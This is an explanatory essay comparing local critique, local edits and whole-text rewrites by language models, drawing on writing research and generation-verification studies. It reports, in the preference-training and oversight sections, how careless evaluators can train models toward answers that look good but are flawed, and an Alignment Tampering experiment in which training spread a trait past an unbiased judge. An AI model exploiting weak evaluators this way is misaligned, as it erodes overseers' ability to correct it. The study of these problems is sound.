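# Local critique and whole-text rewriting by language models, and what the difference means for oversight

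## Critiquing, editing, rewriting and rating a text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it, after training on a very large body of writing. More than a billion people use such models, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). A model can comment on a draft or write a new one, and theKquality of the two can differ a good deal. For example, a model may correctly point out a wrong date in a paragraph but, when asked for a corrected version, fix the date and also change the wording so much that the paragraph sounds like someone else wrote it.

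Developers train models on judgments of text. They also rely on people, increasingly with help from other models, for oversight, which means checking and correcting what a model does. If comments on particular faults carry better information than scores or rewrites, they might make better training data and be more helpful to the people doing oversight. This is a hypothesis, and several results limit it or count against it.

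### Four operations on one paragraph

Here is an invented paragraph:

> My uncle Teo fixed clocks the way other men pick fights. He would lean over the counter, glare at some poor mantel clock and mutter. Nothing with a battery got past the door. On the wall he'd hung a photo of the first men on the moon, July 1968, because one of them, he said, had worn a proper wind-up watch. Was he right? Search me, I was nine, and I believed him about everything except the soup.

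The paragraph's only factual error is the date of the Apollo 11 landing, which was in July 1969. The detail about the watch is accurate, since Buzz Aldrin wore a hand-wound Omega. A reader or a model can critique, edit, rewrite or rate the paragraph.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What survives about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | The paragraph | "'July 1968' is wrong; the landing was in July 1969." | Its place, its nature and the remedy |
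| Local edit | The paragraph and a critique or instruction | "1968" becomes "1969"; the other 77 words stand | Its place and the remedy, but no reason |
| Whole-text rewrite | The paragraph and a request to improve it | A new version from first word to last | The right date, mixed in with many other changes |
| Whole-output rating | The paragraph, or two versions of it | "6 out of 10", or "the second is better" | Neither its place nor its nature |

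A critique leaves the paragraph's errors in place, and it can itself be mistaken. A model might wrongly object to the wind-up watch and word that objection as confidently as the sound one about the date.

A local edit changes a marked passage and nothing else. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, describes a method in which the model supplies the exact string to replace, including spaces, and the new string. Software then makes the swap, which guarantees that the rest of the text stays the same. Asking a model for small changes gives no such guarantee. Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to make only grammar edits to essays and found that the meaning still shifted significantly.

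A whole-text rewrite of Teo's paragraph might come out like this:

> My uncle Teo was a clock repairman who approached his craft with fierce determination. He would lean over the counter, carefully studying each timepiece and murmuring to himself. He refused to work on anything battery-powered. On his wall hung a photograph of the July 1969 moon landing, a tribute to the mechanical watch worn by one of the astronauts. At nine years old, I believed every word he said.

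The rewrite gets the date right and every sentence is competent, but it turns the glare into careful study and states Teo's claim about the watch, which the narrator couldn't vouch for, as plain fact. It also drops the soup, so a child who believed nearly everything now believes "every word". That is a new error, and no fact-checker would catch it without the original. The example is invented, but the direction of the changes is realistic. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) put 300 personal narratives through three leading models and found that all three moved 13 markers of style the same way, whether the instruction was to improve the text or just to rewrite it.

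In a whole-text rewrite the model produces the entire text again, but it need not change much. In principle it could reproduce everything except the fault. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give an example that comes close in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The refined summary was formally a whole new answer, but it only added "in the video game Minecraft" and split one sentence in two, and otherwise kept the wording. Developers can also choose which operation a user gets. OpenAI reports in *Introducing canvas*, about an editing interface for ChatGPT, that it trained its model to make targeted edits when the user had selected some text and to favour rewrites otherwise.

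Suppose a reader rates Teo's paragraph 6 out of 10. Another version, with the correct date but a botched last line, might also get a 6. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, calls this kind of scoring many-to-one because quite different errors can receive the same number, which doesn't show where or why something went wrong. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) say a preference label carries a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of the paragraph's 78 words takes more than six such answers, and explaining what is wrong with that word takes still more information.

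A reader's preference between two texts is easier to interpret when the texts differ in fewer ways. Teo's original and the locally edited version differ only in one digit of the date, so a careful reader who prefers the edited version can only be responding to the date. A reader who prefers the full rewrite to the original could be responding to the date, the smoother sentences or the missing soup. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) note that one of two sampled responses is rarely better in every respect, and they build pairs that differ by a single revision.

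### How a model produces text

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model processes all the text so far, including the request and any draft the user has pasted in, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so a text of *n* tokens takes *n* runs. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual kind of model never revises a token it has emitted, so an early mistake stays in place and the later text builds on it. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that a separate correction step can still repair the text afterwards. A critique followed by a local edit is one such step.

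A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports, from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals, that when the model writes rhyming verse it considers possible rhyme words in advance and writes the line to reach one. A less common design, the diffusion language model, starts from masked or random tokens and refines the sequence over several passes. Google and NVIDIA have both released models of this type. But Kuleshov and colleagues point out that in standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in, unless developers add a way to mask or overwrite it again.

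A model rewriting a text therefore has to choose every word of the original again. Suppose each of Teo's 78 words had a 99 per cent chance of coming back unchanged, independently of the others. The whole paragraph would then survive about 46 per cent of the time. Real models can copy long passages exactly when the task calls for it, so copying errors probably account for the smaller share of the changes. The larger share presumably occurs because training has made some continuations more likely than the writer's wording. "Carefully studying each timepiece" is a more probable phrase than "glare at some poor mantel clock". When the model uses an editing tool, it generates only two short strings, the old wording, which must match the draft exactly, and the new. The bias towards probable phrases can then alter the replacement but not the other 77 words.

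### Easier to check, safer to change little

People discussing this subject tend to conflate two claims. The checking claim is that finding a fault is easier than producing a faultless text. The preservation claim is that changing a little of a text keeps more of what was good in it than changing everything. Either claim can be true without the other.

Saunders and colleagues used 3-SAT as one of their test tasks. In this logic puzzle, the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause in a list comes out true. A critique names a clause that fails, which takes one pass down the list, while finding a set of values that works can take a long search. 3-SAT is therefore about as clear an example as there is of checking being easier than solving. But a revision has no reason to preserve the old attempt, because a completely new solution is as good as one made by flipping a single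 value.

Suppose instead that the mistake had been about Teo himself, say that the photo really hung in the kitchen of his flat. No model could find that mistake from the text alone. A model could write a fluent, plausible paragraph far more easily than it could find the mistake, so the checking claim would fail. A local edit would still leave alone 77 words that a rewrite would put at risk.

The preservation claim is trivial if it means only that editing one word leaves the others unchanged. It should be worded to say that the extra changes in a rewrite are mostly losses and that the small edit is enough to fix the problem, since either of these could be false. A one-word edit won't fix a paragraph whose problem is its order or argument.

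Repair and preservation are easier to separate in program code, since tests can show whether the fault is gone and a comparison of versions can show what else changed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that leading models passed more than 76 per cent of unit tests after debugging, but their precision, roughly the share of their edits that the repair needed, stayed below 45 per cent even when they were explicitly told to change as little as possible. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that instructions to preserve the original, and further training, made repairs more faithful without making them less correct. If so, much of the excess editing is a habit that training can change rather than a necessary result of token-by-token generation. Unlike code, prose has a voice that edits can damage, so neither result settles what happens when models edit prose.

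### Preference training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Pre-training on an enormous quantity of text produces a base model, and post-training refines it for use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A base model gave George W. Bush's name but continued into a jumble of governors, executive orders and calendar facts, while a model with post-training answered in two sentences.

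Preference training is the part of post-training that uses judgments by people or other models about which outputs they prefer. The developer samples two or more outputs from the model for the same request, and a judge compares them. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more with a human judge and less than a cent with a model. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, and that model judgments are the reverse. Judges often use a graded scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but developers commonly reduce the grade to a preference pair, in which one output is labelled better and the other worse. These labels are relative, so both outputs may be wrong.

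Developers then take one of two routes. In the older one, they fit a reward model, a second model trained to give the preferred output in each pair a higher score. The language model produces new outputs and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a reward model. Developers may repeat the cycle several times.

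In the standard set-up, the reward applies to the whole response. If a judge prefers the rewritten Teo paragraph because the date is right, training reinforces the entire rewrite, including the phrase "fierce determination". Working out which part of an output earned the reward is called credit assignment, and with whole-output ratings it has to be done statistically, across many ratings. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) observes that even when a model acting as judge writes out its reasons before giving a score, training typically uses only the score.

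A reward model can learn to penalise wrong dates whatever the text's style if it is trained on many thousands of pairs in which wrong dates and smooth prose occur independently. Problems arise when the two are correlated. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately created a correlation of this kind by training a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not. They then ran ordinary preference training with GPT-4.1 judging helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge had no bias towards the word; between answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. But the share of answers containing "AI" still rose from about 19 per cent to essentially all of them, both with a reward model and with DPO. The increase did not occur when the researchers removed the link between quality and the keyword.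 The link was artificial and strong, so the size of the effect is little guide to ordinary training, but the mechanism requires neither malice nor a mistake by the judge.

### Why oversight depends on the feedback

Preference training is one of the main ways people tell a model what they want from it, so the model picks up faults in their judgments. Saunders and colleagues worry that if evaluators don't check outputs carefully, a model may learn to produce answers that look good to them but are systematically flawed. A judge who doesn't remember the year of the moon landing will rate Teo's paragraph on how it reads. The rating then rewards polish, and the date can stay wrong through any number of rounds. This hardly matters for a paragraph about an uncle, but it might for a long program or a medical summary. As models take on work that few people can evaluate unaided, it will become normal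 for judges to miss errors.

Training needs a faithful supervision signal, meaning feedback that marks real faults in the right place without rewarding unrelated changes. Critiques are a candidate because, as Saunders and colleagues note, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. A judge who reads "the landing was in July 1969" can check it in an encyclopedia in a few seconds. The objection to the wind-up watch takes longer to check, and a judge who accepts it unchecked will penalize a true sentence.

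## How human writers find and fix problems in a draft

Researchers on writing distinguished finding faults from fixing them decades before anyone compared the two in language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in American schools and colleges, they studied why experienced writers revise better than students. They collected successive drafts, counted the changes and asked writers to think aloud as they worked. Their results support part of the comparison with models, but also suggest that purely local revision is typical of beginners.

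### Detecting a problem and diagnosing it

Linda Flower, John Hayes, Linda Carey, Karen Schriver and James Stratman published a detailed account of revision in 1986 and a fuller version in 1987. *Revision*, a survey of the research (Guislain, 1988), explains their account step by step. A writer starts with a task definition, a mostly unspoken idea of what revising involves, which determines what kinds of fault to look for. The writer then reads the draft, and different faults require different kinds of reading. Spotting a misspelling takes little more than decoding the words, spotting a factual error takes knowledge of the world, and noticing that a text is disorganized requires working out what the writer was trying to do.

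Flower and colleagues distinguish detection, when a writer senses that something is wrong, from diagnosis, when the writer recognises the problem as one of a familiar kind. Someone reading the paragraph about Uncle Teo might feel that it ends oddly but be unable to say why. Another reader might trace the oddness to the soup, which hasn't been mentioned before, and then see that the surprise is the joke and should stay. A critique is a written diagnosis because it names the fault, whereas a rating of 6 out of 10 shows at most that the reader detected one.

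The writer then chooses whether to ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, rewrite or revise. Flower and colleagues use "rewrite" to mean redrafting or paraphrasing the gist without relying on a diagnosis, and "revise" to mean keeping the existing text and applying a known remedy to a diagnosed problem. A writer can do either at any scale, such as rewriting a single clumsy sentence or revising a whole essay after diagnosing that its conclusion belongs at the start. So a language model's whole-text rewrite could in principle rest on a careful diagnosis, and its local edit could be a paraphrase made without one.

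### What a writer gains and loses by rewriting

Flower and colleagues also ran an experiment, described in Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*. They asked students, teachers and professional writers to turn a coach's letter to a colleague about college sports into a handout for freshmen. The researchers had planted problems in the letter. The expert writers detected only 58 per cent of these, but 91 per cent were gone from their finished versions. At least 33 per cent of the planted problems therefore disappeared without the experts detecting them.

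Becker reports two explanations. Under the precedence rule, a writer who finds a problem with the whole text makes it the priority and stops looking for smaller ones. Under the density rule, a writer who finds many problems decides that rewriting everything is quicker. In both cases, rewriting removes the small faults along with the sentences that contained them. This is a good argument for rewriting, because an editor who repaired only the detected problems would have left 42 per cent of the problems in the handout.

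The figures cover only planted problems, so they don't show how much sound material the experts lost. The experts also had little reason to keep the coach's wording, since the handout had a new purpose and new readers. Teo's paragraph is nearly the opposite case, with one wrong digit and a voice worth keeping. Rewriting did not work well for the students, who had more trouble detecting the planted problems and added many new ones.

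Rewriting appeals to inexperienced writers because it needs no diagnosis. According to Becker, they expect it to be easier and don't realise how much it will tax their memory, since they have to plan what to say and find words for it at the same time. The result is also hard to check, because a writer who knows only that a sentence is wrong can't easily tell whether its replacement is wrong in the same way. Revising from a diagnosis avoids some of these difficulties, but it depends on knowing many common problems and their remedies, which takes years to learn. Flower and colleagues drew a parallel with chess masters, who in one study planned no further ahead than ordinary players but planned better moves.

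The gap between judging and fixing is clearer in children. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had ninety pupils in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades stop after every sentence they wrote. Each pupil chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explained the choice, picked one of six remedies and attempted the change. Guislain reports that the pupils mostly chose suitable evaluations, but only the eighth-graders, on average, gave suitable reasons for them. Becker adds that the changes usually didn't improve the writing, though 74 per cent of the children thought the procedure made writing easier.

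That seems to support the checking claim, but only for a weak kind of checking. The children could tell that something was wrong with a sentence but often couldn't say what, and a comment that says only that something is wrong would be little use as a critique. Scardamalia and Bereiter also thought that a person could become a fluent, prolific writer without ever getting good at diagnosing problems in a text. If so, skill at writing can also exceed skill at diagnosis.

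### Changing words and reshaping the argument

*Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) is the best-known comparison of how students and experienced writers revise. Twenty college freshmen and twenty experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics, each wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers sorted the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by level (word, phrase, sentence or theme). She also interviewed every writer three times.

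The students treated revision as rewording. They looked for livelier words, often in a thesaurus. They noticed repeated words but not repeated ideas, so they sometimes made the same point again in different words. They stopped when they could find no broken rules, such as a sentence ending in a preposition. When Sommers asked why they hadn't changed more, they answered in effect that they "knew something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. In the terms Flower and colleagues later used, they had detected a problem but couldn't diagnose it.

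The experienced writers said their main aim was to find the shape of their argument. Word choice could wait until they had found it. Their next concern was the reader. For example, one who was writing about the energy crisis replaced public examples with private ones because these would be less controversial and so more persuasive.

Sommers didn't have anyone rate the essays, so her study shows that the two groups revised differently, not that reshaping produced better texts. Guislain thinks it was probably safe to assume that the experienced writers' essays were better. But the amount of revision appears to be a poor guide to quality. In a study of one hundred high-school seniors by Lillian Bridwell, which Guislain also describes, one of the least revised papers earned high marks, and the most heavily revised papers ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

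In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte sorted changes more finely, separating surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, from text-base changes, which alter the content. Each class has two types, shown here with invented changes to Teo's paragraph.

| Kind of change | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: formal | Spelling, tense, punctuation, abbreviation, format | "he'd hung" becomes "he had hung" |
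| Surface: meaning-preserving | A paraphrase with the same content | "Nothing with a battery" becomes "Nothing battery-powered" |
| Text-base: microstructure | New content, but a summary would stay the same | "1968" becomes "1969" |
| Text-base: macrostructure | A summary would have to change | The narrator now believes nothing Teo says |

The smallest edit in the table alters a single digit, yet it counts as a change of meaning. A writer could in theory paraphrase every sentence and make only surface changes, but in practice it is hard to paraphrase without changing the meaning, as when the rewrite turned Teo's glare into careful study. Abdulhai and colleagues asked language models for grammar edits, which are formal changes in this scheme, and the models changed the meaning as well.

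Faigley and Witte used the scheme to compare six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. According to Guislain, the inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, but when they revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more macrostructure changes than those students had. With six people per group, the exact pattern may not be reliable. Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997), in *La révision de texte*, built on the same levels to compare 35 secondary-school students with eight teachers of French. The two groups' revisions again differed in more than the number of corrections.

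However, skilled revisers don't necessarily begin with the large problems. In *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990) gave 48 adults and 48 ten-year-olds a short text about dolphins with three faults inside sentences and three in how the sentences fitted together. A simple word processor recorded every move. Among the people who came close to restoring the text, only 28 followed an order that the researchers could identify, and only two of these, both adults, fixed the structure before the sentences. With the story version, seven of the ten expert adults in this group fixed both kinds of fault in a single pass. With the descriptive version, the adults more often fixed the sentences first. The texts had a known correct form, so nobody had to discover an argument, but the experiment shows that people can repair a text's structure through a series of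 individual changes, without rewriting the whole text.

### Eight minutes of instruction

Students may stick to small changes because they can't make larger ones or because they think that is what revising means. Sommers favoured the second explanation, which fits a survey that Guislain cites. Most of the 248 college freshmen surveyed said their teachers had seldom or never required revision beyond correcting errors.

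Wallace and Hayes (1991), in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, asked two groups of freshmen to revise a text the experimenters supplied. One group first had eight minutes of instruction in revising globally, meaning at the level of the whole text, and the other was simply told to make the text better. The instructed students made significantly more global revisions and produced significantly better texts. The improvement seemed to extend across the group rather than come from a few strong writers. Eight minutes is too short to teach much skill, so the students presumably already had some ability to revise globally, but their usual idea of revision didn't lead them to use it.

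In *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?* (1996), Wallace, Hayes and colleagues found the same benefit when students revised their own drafts of college application letters. In a second experiment, the prompt did not improve revisions by students with low verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. The prompt gives writers a better definition of the task, which helps those who can already carry it out.

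The parallel with language models is fairly direct, because people often ask them to "make this better" too. A model's response depends partly on how it interprets the request, so it is only partly evidence of what the model can do. *When Models Edit Too Much* supports this, since instructions to preserve the original code made models' repairs more faithful. But Wallace and Hayes improved texts by asking for larger revisions, which is evidence against assuming that smaller edits are better.

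### Is local revision a novice's habit?

Some skilled writers go further than reshaping and seem to start again. One of Sommers's experienced writers described crossing out three pages, writing two, crossing out a fourth and rewriting it, all within one draft. Another kept writing a first draft until they knew what they had to say. In a study of four skilled college writers who had tried to publish in student magazines, three produced new drafts that appeared to begin from scratch. Close comparison showed that they were elaborating on their earlier drafts, in ways that Faigley and Witte's categories didn't capture well. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but it shows that a writer can produce an entirely new text while still building on the old one.

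Starting again may help even beginners. In an experiment with inexperienced college writers, some had to write their second draft without seeing the first and got the earlier material back only for the third. Their final drafts were longer and better than those of students who could see all their earlier drafts. This is probably because writers find it hard to depart from their first wording. A local edit preserves that wording, which is a drawback when the wording keeps the writer from seeing a better plan.

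These results count against any general rule that small changes are best. They count less against local critique, because the novice's weakness lies in what the novice notices. Sommers's students changed words because they attended to words. An expert who reads for the argument, finds it sound and corrects one date makes an equally small change for a much better reason. A critique can also identify a specific problem in the essay's structure, such as a fourth paragraph that answers an objection the essay doesn't raise until the sixth. This research gives reason to doubt feedback that can only mark faults inside sentences, because it could miss the same larger problems the students missed, even if every mark were accurate.

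### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Jill Fitzgerald's definition of revision, quoted in Haar's *Definitions and Distinctions*, begins with spotting a discrepancy between the text the writer intended and the text on the page. Writers revising their own work know what they intended, as Teo's nephew or niece knows why the soup is there. A model has only the draft and the request, and must guess the writer's intention. The experiments with other people's texts, such as the coach's letter and the text that Wallace and Hayes supplied, are therefore closer parallels to a model's revision than Sommers's essays are. A model starting afresh also can't draw on an unwritten plan in the writer's memory, which may be what held the skilled writers' successive drafts together.

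Overloaded memory plausibly explains why students add new faults when they rewrite, but it is a less plausible explanation for a language model, which has the whole draft available at every step. The rule that writers rewrite when faults are dense also doesn't fully apply to models. People rewrite a bad draft because it takes less work than fixing faults one at a time, whereas a model can produce a new page in seconds however many faults the draft had.

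The researchers counted changes, checked whether planted problems were gone, and rated the quality of the results. They didn't test whether revision made different people's texts more alike, so their work provides no human baseline for the homogenization that critics find in model rewrites.

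## How well models find faults compared with producing good text

The pupils Scardamalia and Bereiter studied could often tell that a sentence needed work without being able to say why or improve it. Similarly, language models can often recognise a good answer more reliably than they can produce one, but this advantage varies widely with the task and may shrink when the model has to say what is wrong.

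### Why checking can be easier

A model writing an answer has to find an acceptable text among an enormous number of possibilities, and a mistake anywhere can spoil it. A critic already has the text and needs to find only one valid fault to show that something is wrong. The size of this advantage depends on the problem, as Saunders and colleagues illustrate with a hash function, which turns a message into a short code. Computing the code is no harder than checking it, so a critic has no advantage. Finding a message that produces a given code is extremely hard, but checking a proposed message only requires computing its code.

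Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, add that a verdict is a choice between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while an answer takes many choices, each from the full vocabulary. This difference helps a critic less than a judge, because a critic also has to generate text, and that text has to name the right fault.

Finding one fault doesn't show that the rest of a text is sound. To show that, a critic has to check everything, including whether something is missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Some prompts asked whether a single word fitted the rule, and others asked for all the words that did. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly included items, models' results for judging single words rose from 0.60 to 0.77 as the models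 got larger, while their results for listing words rose from 0.26 to 0.48. This supports the claim that models are better at checking single items than at producing complete lists. But when the researchers planted errors in finished sets of answers, models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, which leave nothing on the page to question.

Most of these tests did not let the models reason before answering. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning seems to close this gap only when the model has a simple rule to apply to each item in turn, which a critic of prose rarely has.

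Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a proposal to solve climate change. Evaluating it might require answering difficult economic questions, which could depend on predictions about the climate.

### Answering, judging and critiquing with one model

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published an early, influential measurement of these abilities in 2022. The main task they studied was answering a question about one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, with a summary of a paragraph or less. Paid labellers wrote over 6,000 of these questions and summaries. They also judged whether summaries had flaws, wrote critiques, judged whether critiques were valid and helpful, and revised summaries. The team then trained each of five models on all these tasks together. Because each model did every task, the researchers could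 expect any information it had about a fault when writing a summary to be available when critiquing as well.

A yes-or-no verdict and a written critique are hard to compare directly, so the researchers used each to choose between two answers to the same question, then measured the quality of the chosen answers.

| Measure | How an answer is chosen |
|---|---|
| Generator (G) | Take one answer as it comes |
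| Discriminator (D) | Produce two answers and keep the one the model considers less likely to contain a flaw |
| Critique (C) | Produce two answers and a critique of each, and keep the answer whose critique people judge less severe |

The generator-critique gap is C − G, and the discriminator-critique gap is D − C, where G is the quality of the model's ordinary answers, D that of answers chosen using its verdicts, and C that of answers chosen using its critiques. One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, which makes G 50 per cent by definition. With two candidates, even a perfect chooser reaches only 75 per cent, because half the time the ordinary answer is the chosen one, which counts as half a win. With N candidates, the limit is 1 − 1/(2N). For example, with invented figures of 58 per cent for D and 55 per cent for C, the generator-critique gap would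 be five points and the discriminator-critique gap three.

Selecting answers by a model's verdicts or by its critiques gave better results than selecting at random, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. On summaries, verdicts worked better than critiques, by a roughly constant margin across model sizes. Verdicts also worked better on 3-SAT, while critiques worked better on adding six-digit numbers and on a set of reading-comprehension questions. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. In Flower and colleagues' terms, the models detected some faults that they couldn't diagnose.

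This result weighs against the idea that critiques carry better information than ratings. The critiques even had an advantage, because people discarded the invalid ones, while nobody checked the verdicts. However, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have recognised the style of particular labellers and learned that some of them wrote weaker summaries. Such a verdict would help someone choose between two summaries but not correct either of them.

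The critiques also helped people find flaws. Labellers who could see eight model-written critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than labellers working alone. They might have been accepting any plausible objection, so the researchers had some labellers write misleading summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Assisted labellers found the intended flaw 45 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent without help. The labellers who wrote these summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid whether the critic had assistance (71 per cent) or not (73 per cent).

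Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions. The critic had the original passage to compare with the summary, which may explain the apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. With help from the critiques, labellers' average overall rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, so the unassisted ratings had probably been too generous.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, yet their critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often. The best model's critiques were still clearly less helpful than human ones. OpenAI later applied the approach to code with a model called CriticGPT.

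The benefit for revision was less clear. Larger models improved their summaries with or without a written critique. Revising from a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the model first picked the best of several critiques. Even then, producing eight new summaries and keeping the best worked about as well for a similar amount of computation, and producing eight revisions without a written critique may have worked better. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a model may not need to write down a fault to fix it. A person checking the revision may still want to know what the fault was.

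### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

Researchers now usually call this difference the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Computational gaps come from problems like 3-SAT. Aesthetic gaps occur when a model prefers better writing than it can produce. These gaps are hard to measure because people disagree about quality. Factual gaps resemble the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

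Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked the models to supply each fact, to accept a true statement of it and to reject a false one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could supply them, and with enough training they could usually do both. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to supply the original ones much faster than the ability to verify them.

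The researchers also changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A critic in this state would accept outdated statements as well as current ones.

Only the companies that build the leading models know exactly what those models were trained on, so Davidson and colleagues compared facts that people write about to different degrees. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could supply and verify the best-covered facts but could do neither for the most obscure ones. For facts in between, they could often verify an answer that they couldn't supply, so the gap between the two abilities is most useful there. It matters less for a fact as well covered as the date of the moon landing, which a current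 model should be able to both supply and check.

GPT 5.4 was more reliable at checking the scores of basketball games from around 2013 than at recalling them. It gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks each claim separately. If its errors are independent, it will support only the right person 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong person 2.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, it will accept both claims or reject both.

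Unlike a dispute between two people, a draft usually consists mostly of true statements. At the same error rates, GPT 5.4 would raise on average 1.8 mistaken objections and 0.88 correct ones to a text with nine true statements and one false one, so two-thirds of its objections would be wrong. When Davidson and colleagues measure verification, they allow for this by subtracting max(α, 1 − α), the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict, where α is the share of wrong statements. For this text, GPT 5.4's accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 81 per cent, worse than the 90 per cent it would get by approving everything. A critic that approved everything would be useless, but the calculation shows why a model that beats recall in a test can still produce mostly bad critiques of a good text.

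More reasoning didn't close the gap in the leading models, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. But reasoning almost eliminated the gap on Chen and colleagues' word lists, presumably because reasoning can help a model apply a rule but can't help it recall a basketball score it never learned well.

### When judging is no better than producing

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models could choose well among their own answers. Each model produced several answers to questions in mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. The researchers scored a randomly chosen answer to measure generation, then showed the model all its answers and scored the one it picked. The second score minus the first corresponds to Saunders and colleagues' D − G, except that Jiang and colleagues used prompts and a few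 examples, with no special training. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one.

The researchers made "no better" the default hypothesis, so their results show only that they found no reliable benefit, not that there was none. A model that makes the same mistake in every answer also has no better answer to choose. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-4-turbo, did slightly better at choosing on nearly every task. Still, the results are a reason to question the assumption that a model can improve its work just by judging it.

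A model may be a particularly poor judge of its own work. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, most of the stronger critics were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models'. This is probably because whatever leads a model to make an error also leads it to miss the error afterwards. Two smaller models showed the opposite pattern.

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of these, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. A person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would therefore probably judge better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 might still have judged better than it wrote, because the study compared models with people, not a model's judging with its own writing. People sometimes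 confuse these two comparisons.

The paper's most important finding for critique is that GPT-4 did much worse when faults were subtle. It always picked the right summary when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when the alternatives were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

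These models are now old, but newer ones still struggle with subtle faults. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models caught nearly every legal citation to the wrong case. In court opinions, they caught between 36.5 and 60.6 per cent of citations to the right case but the wrong passage. They often treated a passage on the same topic as if it supported the claim. A critic that works this way would do best on faults that a careful reader could find without help.

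### Newer models as critics

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test because an expert can say exactly where an argument fails. In Pandit, Xu and colleagues' *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult problems and then checked each step of their own solutions. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak support for the claim that models check better than they write. A model that approved every step would have the same share correct on both measures, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval.

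*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked the errors in each proof and separated those that ruined the argument from those a small correction would fix. The models had to judge whether each proof was valid and explain why. The results for four of the eleven models are below.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
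|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

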